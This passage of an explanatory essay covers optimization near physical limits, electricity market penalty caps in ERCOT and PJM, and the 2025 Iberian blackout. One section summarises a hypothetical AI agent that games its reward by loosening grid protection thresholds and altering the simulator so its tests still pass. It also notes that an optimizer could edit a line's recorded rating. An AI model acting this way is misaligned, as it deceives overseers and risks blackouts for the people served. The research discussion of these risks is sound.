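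The calculation by Nabil and colleagues assumes that disturbances follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a known spread. In practice the variations are never normal, according to *Profitable Process Control*, an article in the trade magazine *Control Engineering*, and processes are typically harder to control near their limits. Data from operation at 90 MW may therefore underestimate the variation at 95 MW.

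Designers of reinforcement learning agents can use back-offs too. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tightens each limit during training by the smallest amount that keeps violations acceptably rare. A larger back-off would be safer but would earn less reward. In all of these cases, people choose how much of an improvement in control to use to move closer to the limit. For example, the operator of the city's line could install the better controller and still keep the target at 90 MW.

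### Limits missing from the objective

Penalties and back-offs protect only the limits designers write down. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about what happens to whatever designers leave out.

Their model describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about, such as the warmth of each room in a house. More of any attribute is better, but all of them compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The designers give an optimizer a score that depends on only some of the attributes and always rises when one of those increases. Their theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its minimum.

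To prove this, suppose that an attribute missing from the score is still above its minimum in the final state. The optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score, and get a better result, so that state could not have been final.

In a house with one small boiler, a controller scored only on the warmth of the living room would close the spare room's radiator, because any heat that goes to the spare room could have gone to the living room. The theorem assumes complete optimization, so it describes the outcome that stronger optimizers move toward, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular one will get.

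Driving a neglected attribute to its minimum can be harmless, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be the best outcome. They prove that optimization must eventually do serious damage under two further conditions: pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute has a low enough minimum. For example, a spare room might never fall below 10°C in a mild climate but could freeze in a cold one.

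Physical systems often have minimums of this kind. If the operator removed the rating from the two-plant problem, the optimizer would send all 150 MW over the line and destroy it. But if the city needed only 110 MW, it could never draw more than that, and the line would keep 15 MW of its margin.

Coupling can also violate the assumption that attributes compete. If the spare room shares a thin wall with the living room, letting it freeze makes the living room harder to heat. The controller might then keep the spare room fairly warm, even though its temperature doesn't count toward the score. Better insulation between the rooms would remove this accidental protection.

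A hard limit raises the minimum. The theorem implies that if the designers required at least 10°C in the spare room, the room would settle at exactly 10°C. They would still need a back-off to allow for a faulty thermometer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two ways to avoid the damage. In the first, the optimizer must leave every attribute missing from the score unchanged, so any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when designers don't know what they have left out. In the second, people regularly revise the score to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the optimizer wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise the score. A homeowner who checks the spare room once a week could correct a slow decline but couldn't prevent a pipe from freezing overnight.

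### Capability and catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to produce catastrophic outcomes, and proves this under certain conditions. The results cover objectives that score the outcomes of actions rather than the actions themselves.

They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent earns reward for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. These changes increase both the agent's reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would probably do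 little harm, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result from behavior chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want. They regard such behavior as useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result when a very capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to the designers' wishes, which they expect to be far worse.

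Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy reward must contain to keep the average result above this threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent, if it tried, could bring about the outcome most likely to be achievable. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of pursuing an unrelated objective. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the unrelated objective would achieve about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With this D, if p is at most one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. They would need to rank a huge number of alternatives because they can't know which ones will be possible.

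Less capable agents can do better. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if the agent's optimization is weak enough. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimization exist, but not how to find them.

These conditions are a poor fit for a controller with a few fixed actions. In the two-plant city, the outcome is mainly the flow on one line, and the optimizer can reach any flow from 0 to 150 MW on a normal day. When p is close to 1, the theorem requires only about 2.3 bits.

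The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, but an engineer who knows that a line can safely carry 100 MW also knows that it can carry 90 MW. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of one another. Random behavior is also not harmless on a power grid, because random generator settings would quickly unbalance supply and demand.

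A simple controller may still be unsafe. The theorem gives a minimum amount of information for a proxy, but a proxy can exceed that minimum and still be badly wrong. The city's optimizer overloaded the line because one penalty was too low.

The hypothetical grid agent fits the conditions better because it can rewrite software, which gives it far more possible actions and outcomes. It can also change the limits. If the city's optimizer could edit the line's recorded rating from 100 to 150 MW, it could send all the original remote plant's power down the line and save $1,500 an hour without incurring a penalty. The line would still begin to fail at 125 MW, and raising the penalty wouldn't help because it applies only to flow above the recorded rating.

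## How do electricity markets decide when a line may be overloaded?

Electricity markets put a price on exceeding a line's limit, as the operator of the two-plant city did with its $40 penalty. The Texas grid operator ERCOT normally sets this price between $2,800 and $5,251 per megawatt of overload. If staying within the limit would cost more, the dispatch software allows the overload.

### From offers to prices

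Security-constrained economic dispatch is the calculation that sets each plant's output, and ERCOT repeats it about every five minutes. "Economic" means that the plan should meet demand at the lowest cost. "Security-constrained" means that it should respect the grid's limits, including those under the N-1 rule. The process has five steps:

1. The owners of power plants and batteries offer electricity at stated prices.
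2. Software estimates the flow on every line, both with all equipment as it is now and after the loss of each major component.
3. The software flags lines that would be close to or above their limits in any of these cases, and an operator activates those limits.
4. The dispatch program finds the cheapest output for each plant, adding a penalty for any active limit that the plan exceeds.
5. The program calculates a price for each location.

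An N-1 limit applies to a flow that would occur only after a failure. Suppose two identical lines run side by side to a town, each rated at 100 MW and carrying 60 MW. If one fails, the other must carry all 120 MW, which is 20 MW above its rating. The plan therefore violates the N-1 rule, even though both lines are now well below their ratings.

To correct this, the program needs each plant's shift factor for each line, which is the change in the line's flow when the plant produces one more megawatt for customers elsewhere. In Hedman's triangle of towns, the shift factors for the line from A to C are 2/3 for a plant at A and 1/3 for a plant at B.

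Moving one megawatt of production from A to B lowers the flow on the line by 1/3 MW and costs an extra $20, because power costs $50 at A and $70 at B. Lowering the flow by a full megawatt means moving three megawatts, at a cost of $60. In general,

shadow price = difference in offer prices ÷ difference in shift factors.

The shadow price then determines what electricity costs in each place. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) gives the formula:

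price at a location = λ − the sum over all lines of (shift factor × shadow price).

Here λ is the price of power before any adjustment for crowded lines. In the triangle, λ is the $90 price at C. The price at A is 90 − (2/3 × 60) = $50, and the price at B is 90 − (1/3 × 60) = $70. Each price equals the local plant's cost, so neither owner would gain by departing from the plan. A plant whose output relieves a crowded line has a negative shift factor and receives more than λ.

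### What an overload costs in Texas

ERCOT caps the shadow price of every line limit, and the cap serves as the penalty for exceeding that limit. The cap is highest for base-case limits, which apply to the grid with all its equipment in service. For N-1 limits, the cap depends on the line's voltage.

| Type of limit | Cap (per MW) | Largest price difference accepted at a 2% shift-factor difference (per MWh) | Same, at a 60% difference |
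|---|---|---|---|
| Base case or voltage | $5,251 | $105.02 | $3,150.60 |
| N-1, above 200 kV | $4,500 | $90 | $2,700 |
| N-1, 100 to 200 kV | $3,500 | $70 | $2,100 |
| N-1, below 100 kV | $2,800 | $56 | $1,680 |

Suppose a 345 kV line is over its N-1 limit, and the shift factors of the two plants that could help differ by 2 percentage points. Taking one megawatt off the line means moving 50 MW of production from one plant to the other. If the replacement power costs $90/MWh more, the move costs $4,500 an hour, which equals the cap. At $91/MWh more, it would cost $4,550, so the cheapest plan would leave the line over its limit and incur the penalty.

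An overload can therefore be the cheapest choice even when replacement power is inexpensive. In the two-plant city, every megawatt moved to the local plant takes a full megawatt off the line, so a cap of just over $30 is enough to prevent the overload. If each megawatt moved took only 0.5% of a megawatt off the line, preventing the overload at the same $30 price difference would require a shadow price of $6,000, which is above all of ERCOT's caps.

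ERCOT outlines a way to choose a cap based on this problem. The planner decides the smallest shift factor at which a plant is still effective enough to use, and the most that a congested line should be able to change the price at that plant. The cap is the second figure divided by the first, so the document's sample values of 10% and $500/MWh give a cap of $5,000.

A much higher cap on the shadow price would prevent more overloads but also raise prices for everyone near the line. ERCOT gives the example of a plant offering power at $2,000/MWh, the market's offer cap, and another whose power costs nothing. If their shift factors differ by 2%, the program will use the expensive plant only if the shadow price can reach $100,000.

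If the overload remained even at that price, the price at a location with a shift factor of −50% would rise by $50,000 per megawatt-hour. With a cap of $5,251, it would rise by $2,625.50. ERCOT concludes that no set of caps can meet its reliability and efficiency goals while keeping every local price within the offer cap.

The same penalty therefore determines both how strongly the software protects a line and how much nearby customers pay when that protection fails. An engineer concerned only with the line might choose a far higher penalty. ERCOT uses one in its day-ahead market, which schedules plants for the next day and where the penalty has a different role. There, the penalty for breaking an N-1 limit on a line above 150 kV is $1 million. The rules require day-ahead schedules to satisfy transmission limits, and the penalties must also outweigh the cost of starting plants. The real-time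 dispatch doesn't decide whether to start plants.

Some real-time limits, called interconnection reliability operating limits, can carry a much higher price. Violating them could make the grid unstable or cause failures to spread. ERCOT first applies the ordinary $5,251 cap to them. If that isn't enough, it can calculate a new cap from the penalty for failing to meet demand, which is higher than the offer cap. It subtracts the lowest offer price assumed for a chosen plant from that penalty, then divides the result by the plant's shift factor. If the shift factor is 10%, the new cap is about ten times the penalty. Turning the plant down to protect the limit is then worthwhile even if some demand goes unmet.

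### Limits that dispatch cannot resolve

Sometimes no available combination of plants can bring a line within its limit without exceeding the price cap. ERCOT calls the limit irresolvable if this lasts for more than two consecutive hours on more than four days in a row, or for more than 20 hours in any 30 days. It may then lower the cap, though one might expect repeated violations to call for a higher cap.

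To set the lower cap, ERCOT finds the least effective plant that could still help, ignoring any whose shift factor is under 2% in magnitude. It divides that plant's highest permitted offer by the magnitude of its shift factor. For example, an offer of $100/MWh and a shift factor of −4% give $2,500. The lower cap is this figure or $2,000, whichever is larger, but never more than the ordinary cap. At $2,500, the plant would be worth running even if power elsewhere were free.

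The cap can fall further if prices stay high. ERCOT keeps a running total of what a well-placed plant could have earned above its estimated fuel cost while the limit was binding. Once the total exceeds $95,000 per megawatt in a calendar year, the cap falls to $2,000 or less for the rest of that year. The plant in the example would then be worth running only if power elsewhere cost at least $20/MWh. The lower cap protects customers from high prices, but it can also mean that the software does less to relieve the line.

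ERCOT must then look for solutions other than a higher price. Within ten business days, it reviews maintenance outages that contribute to the problem and recalls equipment to service where feasible. Within 30 days, it develops plans for operators to relieve the line, and within 90 days it looks for automatic protection schemes or new transmission projects. In the next annual transmission plan, it must also identify projects that would make a recurrence less likely.

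ERCOT's *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) lists nine such limits that remained at the start of 2026, after the annual review removed none. Four had a cap of $2,000, four kept the ordinary cap for their voltage, and one had a cap slightly below the ordinary one. In one case, the loss of a transformer at Fredericksburg would overload another at Gillespie. Paying existing plants more can't fix this kind of overload if none of them is in the right place.

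Operators can also act outside the dispatch program while a limit is violated. ERCOT lists several options:

- switching lines in or out to redirect power
- moving customers' demand to neighboring distribution lines
- starting additional plants
- moving reserve duties to other plants, to free capacity where it is needed
- overriding the output limits that the dispatch program uses for a plant
- preparing to cut off some customers

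These steps can relieve a line in ways the dispatch program did not account for. *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes similar measures at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. During two hot spells in September 2026, transmission limits kept some power from reaching crowded areas around Washington. To protect the grid, PJM called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use, and federal emergency orders allowed some plants to run beyond their normal operating limits.

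### When one line has several limits

The N-1 rule can give a single line many limits, one for each failure that would overload it. If the dispatch program can keep the line within all of them, usually only the tightest binds, and the others have a shadow price of zero. But if the line violates them all, each limit's shadow price reaches its cap and adds to local prices.

Holt (2025), in *NPRR Comments*, reports that at 6:55 a.m. on February 19, 2025, two Texas lines each had four active limits, all at the $3,500 cap. Together, these raised the price at one battery by about $20,500, to $24,480.85/MWh. With only the most influential limit active for each line, the price would have been $9,312.80/MWh. Holt works for the Lower Colorado River Authority, a Texas utility that proposed a rule against activating redundant limits.

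Overlapping limits can also change the dispatch. If the plants' output affects four limits in almost the same way, four penalties of $3,500 act like one of $14,000. The program would then use a remedy costing $6,000 per megawatt, which it would not use if only one limit were active. In Holt's example, all eight limits stayed at their caps, so the extra penalty did not bring the lines within their limits, though it may have reduced the overloads.

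The dispute was mostly about how similar two limits must be to count as redundant. ERCOT had already improved the tool that helps operators choose limits by hand, and it treated shift factors within 2% of each other as nearly identical. A 2% threshold would have missed several of the duplicates in Holt's example, so the utility proposed 5%, down from an earlier 10%. The utility also wanted the rule to be mandatory, so that an operator's mistake would lead to a price correction.

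ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) records the responses. ERCOT opposed a mandatory rule, partly because operators might need flexibility to keep the grid reliable. HEN, another market participant, objected to removing limits that the dispatch program could still resolve, because doing so might change dispatch and prices.

In May 2026 ERCOT proposed replacing the similarity threshold with a test of direction. If several failures would each load the same line to at least 98%, and each plant's shift factors have the same sign for all of them, operators should activate only the limit with the largest overload. A group of other participants opposed dropping the similarity threshold, but the committee handling the proposal unanimously endorsed ERCOT's version on July 15, 2026, and the independent market monitor supported it. The proposal still needed approval from the state's utility commission.

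Testing only the direction of each plant's effect is simpler but less precise. Two plants might both relieve a line after either of two failures, but one might help far more after the first failure and the other after the second. If only one limit is active, the program could choose a plan that fixes the larger overload but leaves some of the smaller one.

### PJM's penalties and lowered limits

PJM has a similar system, with a default real-time penalty of $2,000/MWh that it calls a transmission constraint penalty factor. These penalties have become a larger part of electricity prices. The annual figures below come from the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) and the half-year figures from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026), both by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

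| Period | Average energy price (per MWh) | Part due to penalty factors | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $33.74 | $3.01 | 8.9% |
| 2025 | $50.73 | $5.65 | 11.1% |
| January–June 2025 | $51.75 | $5.32 | 10.3% |
| January–June 2026 | $72.54 | $14.75 | 20.3% |

In the first half of 2026, penalty factors added $5.97 billion to the cost of energy, up from $2.10 billion a year earlier. They accounted for 45% of the rise in the average price, more than fuel did. (The half-year report's text gives $3.9 billion as the total added cost, but its table shows that this is the increase.)

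Part of the increase came from a severe winter storm in late January. The number of violations, counted once per limit in each market interval, rose from 11,972 to 22,551. On 500 kV lines, where penalties affect prices more than at lower voltages, the count rose from 1,865 to 8,920, mostly during the storm.

PJM's operators often set a line's limit in the dispatch program below its actual rating, typically by 5%. For a line rated at 1,000 MW, the program would then use a limit of 950 MW, so a flow of 970 MW would incur the penalty and could raise prices even though it is 30 MW below the rating. Monitoring Analytics found that PJM had used lowered limits in 95% of the violations on 500 kV lines in early 2026 and in 74% of those on 230 kV lines.

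The monitor objects to this practice and has recommended ending it since 2015. It considers penalty prices based on lowered limits to be wrong about 94% of the time. It argues that PJM shouldn't lower a limit without substantial analysis, including an assessment of how much the line can carry under current conditions and for how long.

PJM (2025) defended the practice in its response to the monitor's report on 2024. It said that operators were acting early enough to relieve the lines within the time that reliability standards allow, not changing the lines' ratings. They need to act early because plants may respond slowly to instructions and solar or wind output may change quickly. PJM also criticized the monitor for estimating the effect on prices without rerunning the actual dispatch cases.

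The lowered limit is a back-off. PJM has sound reasons for using one, but its size is harder to justify. The flow on a line near a large solar farm probably varies more than the flow on a line serving a steady factory, so a typical reduction of 5% might be too small for the first and too large for the second. Comparing planned and actual flows on each line could test this.

PJM has also had to make some day-ahead limits less strict. In January 2026, it set the day-ahead dispatch penalty for six limits at $2,000 because those limits made it difficult to find a valid schedule (PJM, 2026). PJM had posted similar notices for other limits since 2022. If the available plants can't satisfy every limit, an operator has to relax at least one or change something else, such as demand.

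### Violations, damage and stronger optimizers

A violation in the dispatch program is a poor measure of physical danger. The two lines to the town violate the N-1 rule while each carries only 60% of its rating. One would be overloaded only if the other failed before operators corrected the problem. Flow that violates a lowered limit might stay within the line's rating, even after a failure. And a line loaded above its rating may still have some margin before damage begins.

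However, an N-1 violation means the grid has lost some of its protection. If one of the town's lines failed, the other would immediately carry 20% more than its rating, and operators would have to reduce its flow before it overheated. A base-case violation is more urgent because the flow already exceeds the limit. The PJM counts combine brief and long violations and omit the size of each overload, so they don't measure how much safety margin the grid lost.

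The 2026 figures also can't show whether stronger optimizers cause more overloads, because the storm, demand and the operators' choice of limits all affected them, and nobody compared two optimizers under the same conditions. Ordinary solvers can already find the optimum in real-time dispatch, so a faster solver given the same offers, limits and caps would generally allow the same overloads.

Giving the optimizer control of more equipment could matter more. Many of these violations occur because no suitable plant is available at an acceptable price, so an optimizer that also controlled batteries near the crowded line might prevent them. Cheap new plants on the far side of the line could cause more violations, as in the two-plant city.

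Researchers could test this by rerunning past dispatch cases with the same weather, demand and caps, changing only the equipment that the optimizer controls. But PJM points out that different instructions would have changed how plants responded and the conditions for the next dispatch. A convincing test would therefore need to simulate the grid over several hours, including the operators' manual corrections.

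## Do power grids become less safe when they are run closer to their limits?

Running a grid closer to a limit makes it less safe unless something else makes up for the lost margin. Operators often replace spare capacity with better measurements or faster automation. This can work well, but the grid then depends on sensors and automatic controls that can fail. Margin can also shrink in a quantity that operators watch less closely. When Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, the problem was high voltage, and light loading on Spain's power lines made it worse.

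### Line ratings that follow the weather

A fixed rating assumes hot weather, so on most days a line can safely carry more. Current heats a wire in proportion to the square of the current, and the wire loses heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. When the two balance,

maximum current ∝ √(highest safe wire temperature − air temperature).

Suppose the wire in the two-plant city's line may safely reach 75°C, and its 100 MW rating assumes air at 40°C. On a 20°C day, the temperature difference grows from 35°C to 55°C, so the line can carry √(55/35), or about 1.25, times as much. The flow at which it begins to fail, 125 MW at 40°C, also rises. With the same wind and sun in each case, the figures are:

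| Air temperature | Weather-based rating (MW) | Flow at which failure begins (MW) | Margin at the fixed 100 MW rating (MW) | Margin at the weather-based rating (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 125 | 146 | 46 | 21 |
| 40°C | 100 | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| 45°C | 93 | 119 | 19 | 27 |

The fixed rating leaves a large margin on cool days and a small one on very hot days, while the weather-based rating keeps the margin more even across temperatures. On the 20°C day, the weather-based rating saves the city $750 an hour and uses 25 MW of margin. On the 45°C day, it makes the line safer, which addresses FERC's concern about fixed ratings. FERC's rule requires US transmission companies to adjust ratings every hour for forecast air temperature. Some systems also measure wind, which can cool a wire considerably.

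The measurements and forecasts that replace the spare capacity can be wrong. If the thermometer stuck at 20°C on a 40°C day, the operator would send 125 MW down the line and it would begin to fail. A fixed rating can't cause this mistake. Wind is less reliable than air temperature because it can drop within minutes, and one sheltered stretch can overheat while the rest of the line stays cool. A bad regional forecast would also affect many lines at once. Operators can return to the fixed rating when data are missing, but wrong readings are harder to detect when they look plausible.

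### Schemes that act after a fault

The N-1 rule usually works by preventing overloads. For the town supplied by two 100 MW lines, this means limiting their combined flow to 100 MW. A corrective scheme, which American engineers call a remedial action scheme, lets the lines carry more and fixes the overload after a fault.

Suppose the lines carry 60 MW each and the town has a battery. If one line fails, an automatic scheme detects the failure and starts the battery, which supplies 20 MW and brings the remaining line back to its rating. The line's emergency rating must allow the overload for as long as this takes. If imported power is $30/MWh cheaper than local power, the extra 20 MW of imports saves $600 an hour.

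Each line has lost 10 MW of unused capacity, and the town now depends on a detector, a communication link and a charged battery. If each line fails once a year and the scheme fails to respond 1% of the time, the town will have an uncorrected overload about once in 50 years. A grid with 100 such schemes would have about two uncorrected overloads a year. A scheme could also act when no line has failed, or two schemes could interfere with each other, for example if one relieves its own line by pushing power onto a line that the other protects.

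### Grids that grow for decades

Demand may grow to use whatever capacity these methods free up. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues studied this kind of feedback with OPA, a simulation in which a grid grows and its owners upgrade it over many years.

On each simulated day, demand varies at random around an average that grows by about 1.8% a year. A program sets the output of each plant, keeping lines and plants within their limits. Lines sometimes fail at random, and the program then resets plant output for the remaining system. Any line at its limit may also fail, which can overload others and start a cascade. After a blackout, engineers raise the ratings of the lines that were overloaded.

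Demand growth slowly uses up the grid's margin, and upgrades after blackouts restore some of it. In a simulation of this process, the grid settles into a state where most blackouts are small, but large ones are much more common than they would be if blackout sizes followed a bell curve. Blackouts in North America from 1984 to 1998 followed a similar pattern.

In *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), Carreras and colleagues then tested ways to prevent blackouts. In one test, operators could fix any overload that involved only a few lines. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more common. With fewer small failures to prompt upgrades, the grid could run with many lines near their limits, and an event too big for the operators could then spread widely.

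The N-1 rule also targets small failures. Suppose the town needs 120 MW, one of its lines fails once a year, and both fail together once in 50 years. With two 100 MW lines and no battery, the town would have about 50 small blackouts of 20 MW and one total blackout every 50 years. If the owner upgraded both lines to 120 MW to meet the N-1 rule, the small blackouts would disappear and the total one would remain. Blackouts would be much rarer, but the average one would be larger.

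The N-1 rule could make large blackouts more frequent if the small ones it prevents would have revealed weak points that its calculation misses. It could also make them less frequent, because the capacity it requires can help stop a cascade. Which effect is larger depends on how planners respond to near misses and growing demand. The OPA model leaves out voltage, so it cannot reproduce the blackout in Spain.

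### How Spain lost its voltage margin

The Iberian blackout affected about 55 million people and was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors and names no single root cause.

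Most of these factors involved reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid as equipment stores and releases energy. Producing reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers it. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a power line does both. The amount it produces depends on voltage and stays roughly constant, while the amount it absorbs rises with the square of the current, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

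In Spain, voltage could rise only slightly above the permitted maximum before power plants were allowed to disconnect. The 400 kV grid could run at up to 435 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin was therefore 0 to 5 kV. With Portugal's limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 to 20 kV.

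Spain relied mainly on conventional plants to adjust reactive power in response to voltage, while wind and solar plants kept theirs in a fixed proportion to their output. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) shows how this fixed proportion can raise voltage. At a typical setting, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, which pushes voltage up even if it is already too high.

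Few conventional plants were running that day. The trade publication Strategic Energy reports that Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, had scheduled ten for voltage control, three nuclear and seven gas-fired. One of them withdrew the evening before. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), it was one of only two assigned to the southwest, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. The review also reports that fewer large plants were available for voltage control than at any other time in 2025. The withdrawn plant's location mattered because voltage has to be controlled locally, and most of the remaining plants were in the center and north.

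Some of the plants that did run also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The rules required each plant to meet its target at least 75% of the time, but several large generators fell short and faced no financial penalty.

From 12:03 to 12:08, the grid's power and voltage oscillated about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces this to a solar plant in Badajoz, where the cause was probably a fault in the plant's controls. A slower oscillation, of a kind well known on the European grid, followed from 12:19 to 12:22.

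Operators followed an established procedure to stop the oscillations. They reconnected ten 400 kV lines and reduced exports to France and Portugal. They also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had lowered the voltage. The oscillations stopped, but the grid was left with less voltage margin because the reconnected lines produced reactive power, the lower exports lightened the load on the grid, and fewer reactors were left to absorb the excess.

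Grid operators also called for another gas plant in the south, but it needed an hour and a half to start. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand.

### How protective trips spread the failure

The collapse took less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E and Power Magazine give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
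| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

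When the first transformer tripped at Granada, the voltage on the 400 kV grid there was 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The transformer's protection responded to the voltage on the plant side instead. EPRI explains that transformers adjust their voltage ratio mechanically and typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment. In places, the grid's voltage rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. The plant-side voltage could therefore become too high while the grid voltage was still within its limit.

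The lost plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage at the substation rose to 424 kV after they disconnected. Each later trip also removed reactive absorption and lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage at other plants until their protection disconnected them too. Disconnecting could protect a plant's own equipment, but it put neighboring plants in more danger.

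Not all of these trips were necessary. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten broke the rules. Some plants' thresholds were too low, and some plants disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Red Eléctrica points out that the voltages plants must withstand are minimums, and that no rule required them to disconnect at those voltages.

The evidence on some trips is incomplete. Red Eléctrica concluded that the grid voltage was within limits at the first Badajoz trip. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the panel's recorded value as 435.4 kV, just over the limit, but notes that the loss of generation may already have affected the reading. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some plants tripped because fault records were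 missing.

An automatic corrective scheme also made the voltage problem worse. As plants disconnected and the grid's frequency fell, the scheme cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, as engineers had designed it to do in a shortage of generation. But cutting demand also lightens the load on power lines, so it raised the voltage further, and the scheme could not stop the collapse.

The N-1 check gave no warning either, as Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations had shown the grid to be N-1 secure that morning. Albustami and Taha explain that standard checks like this cover line flows and transmission voltages after conditions settle. They leave out the voltage at each plant's own protection and whether that protection acts before slower controls do.

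Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, a larger safety margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

### Did least-cost scheduling reduce the margin?

Spain's electricity market chose plants largely by price, and voltage control was a separate service. On the day of the blackout, Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, selected ten plants to control voltage and paid them separately. According to Argus Media's *TSO error, generation loss led to blackout* (2025), Spain's energy minister said the market would not have run these plants. The cheapest schedule therefore provided too little voltage control by itself, and Red Eléctrica had to add more.

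EPRI found that some renewable plants cut their output quickly when prices fell below zero and raised it again when prices recovered. Because their reactive power stayed in a fixed ratio to their output, each change also moved the voltage. Some hydroelectric plants that could have helped control the voltage had shut down in response to market signals.

The clearest example comes from Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator. When it had to cut generation to reduce exports, it accepted the cheapest offers nationwide, without considering where the plants were or how the cuts would affect voltage. Most of the accepted offers came from solar plants in the south. Each 100 MW cut there tended to raise voltage, because it could remove about 20 Mvar of reactive absorption and also lightened the load on long lines running north.

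Red Eléctrica and EPRI have different interests, but they agree that price-driven changes in output disturbed the voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest power companies, funded EPRI's review. The Spanish regulator opened cases against both companies and against Red Eléctrica. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the regulator was preparing its first fines, for minor infringements. It had classed some cases as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company.

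There is also good evidence that least-cost scheduling was not enough to cause the blackout. The second step was meant to correct the market's schedule, but Red Eléctrica chose not to replace the plant that withdrew. The government's investigation, summarized by Modern Power Systems, found that Spain had more than enough generating capacity to respond. It did not determine whether Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants, the scheduled plants had performed badly, or both.

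Renewable plants could also have controlled voltage if the rules had required it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had identified this gap in the rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Portugal, which shares a wholesale electricity market with Spain, already required renewable plants to help control voltage. Bialek reports that Portugal's grid had no voltage problems of its own before Spain's collapse brought it down.

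Least-cost scheduling probably reduced the voltage margin, and the safeguards meant to restore it were too weak. This doesn't show that a stronger optimizer would have done more harm. Given the same offers and no voltage limit, a better solver would have chosen much the same plants. A solver that included the limit might have cut generation elsewhere or kept another plant running in the south.

After the blackout in Spain, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ran more gas plants as an extra safety margin to keep the grid stable, a policy known as "reinforced operation." El Español's *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026) links to an estimate that this added €3.57 billion to electricity bills. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that the regulator then cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly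 because of the increased use of gas. The cut gives Red Eléctrica a financial reason to keep less safety margin.

Better control may provide the same protection at a lower cost. Acosta (*Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*, 2026) reports that 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity that could help control voltage had permission to do so by late October, 5 gigawatts more than three months earlier. Over the same period, Spain relied less on gas plants to solve grid problems. But using renewable plants to control voltage also makes the grid more dependent on their software. A control fault at one renewable plant probably started the first oscillation on the day of the blackout.

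### What AI does in control rooms

As of late 2026, AI still mostly advises grid operators. It forecasts demand and renewable output, flags unusual readings and suggests actions to engineers. For example, Britain's grid operator uses machine learning to forecast solar power. Learned controllers that switch lines or adjust plants by themselves are still mostly limited to simulations and trials. Older automation, such as dispatch programs, voltage regulators and protective relays, handles most direct control by following rules that engineers have written.

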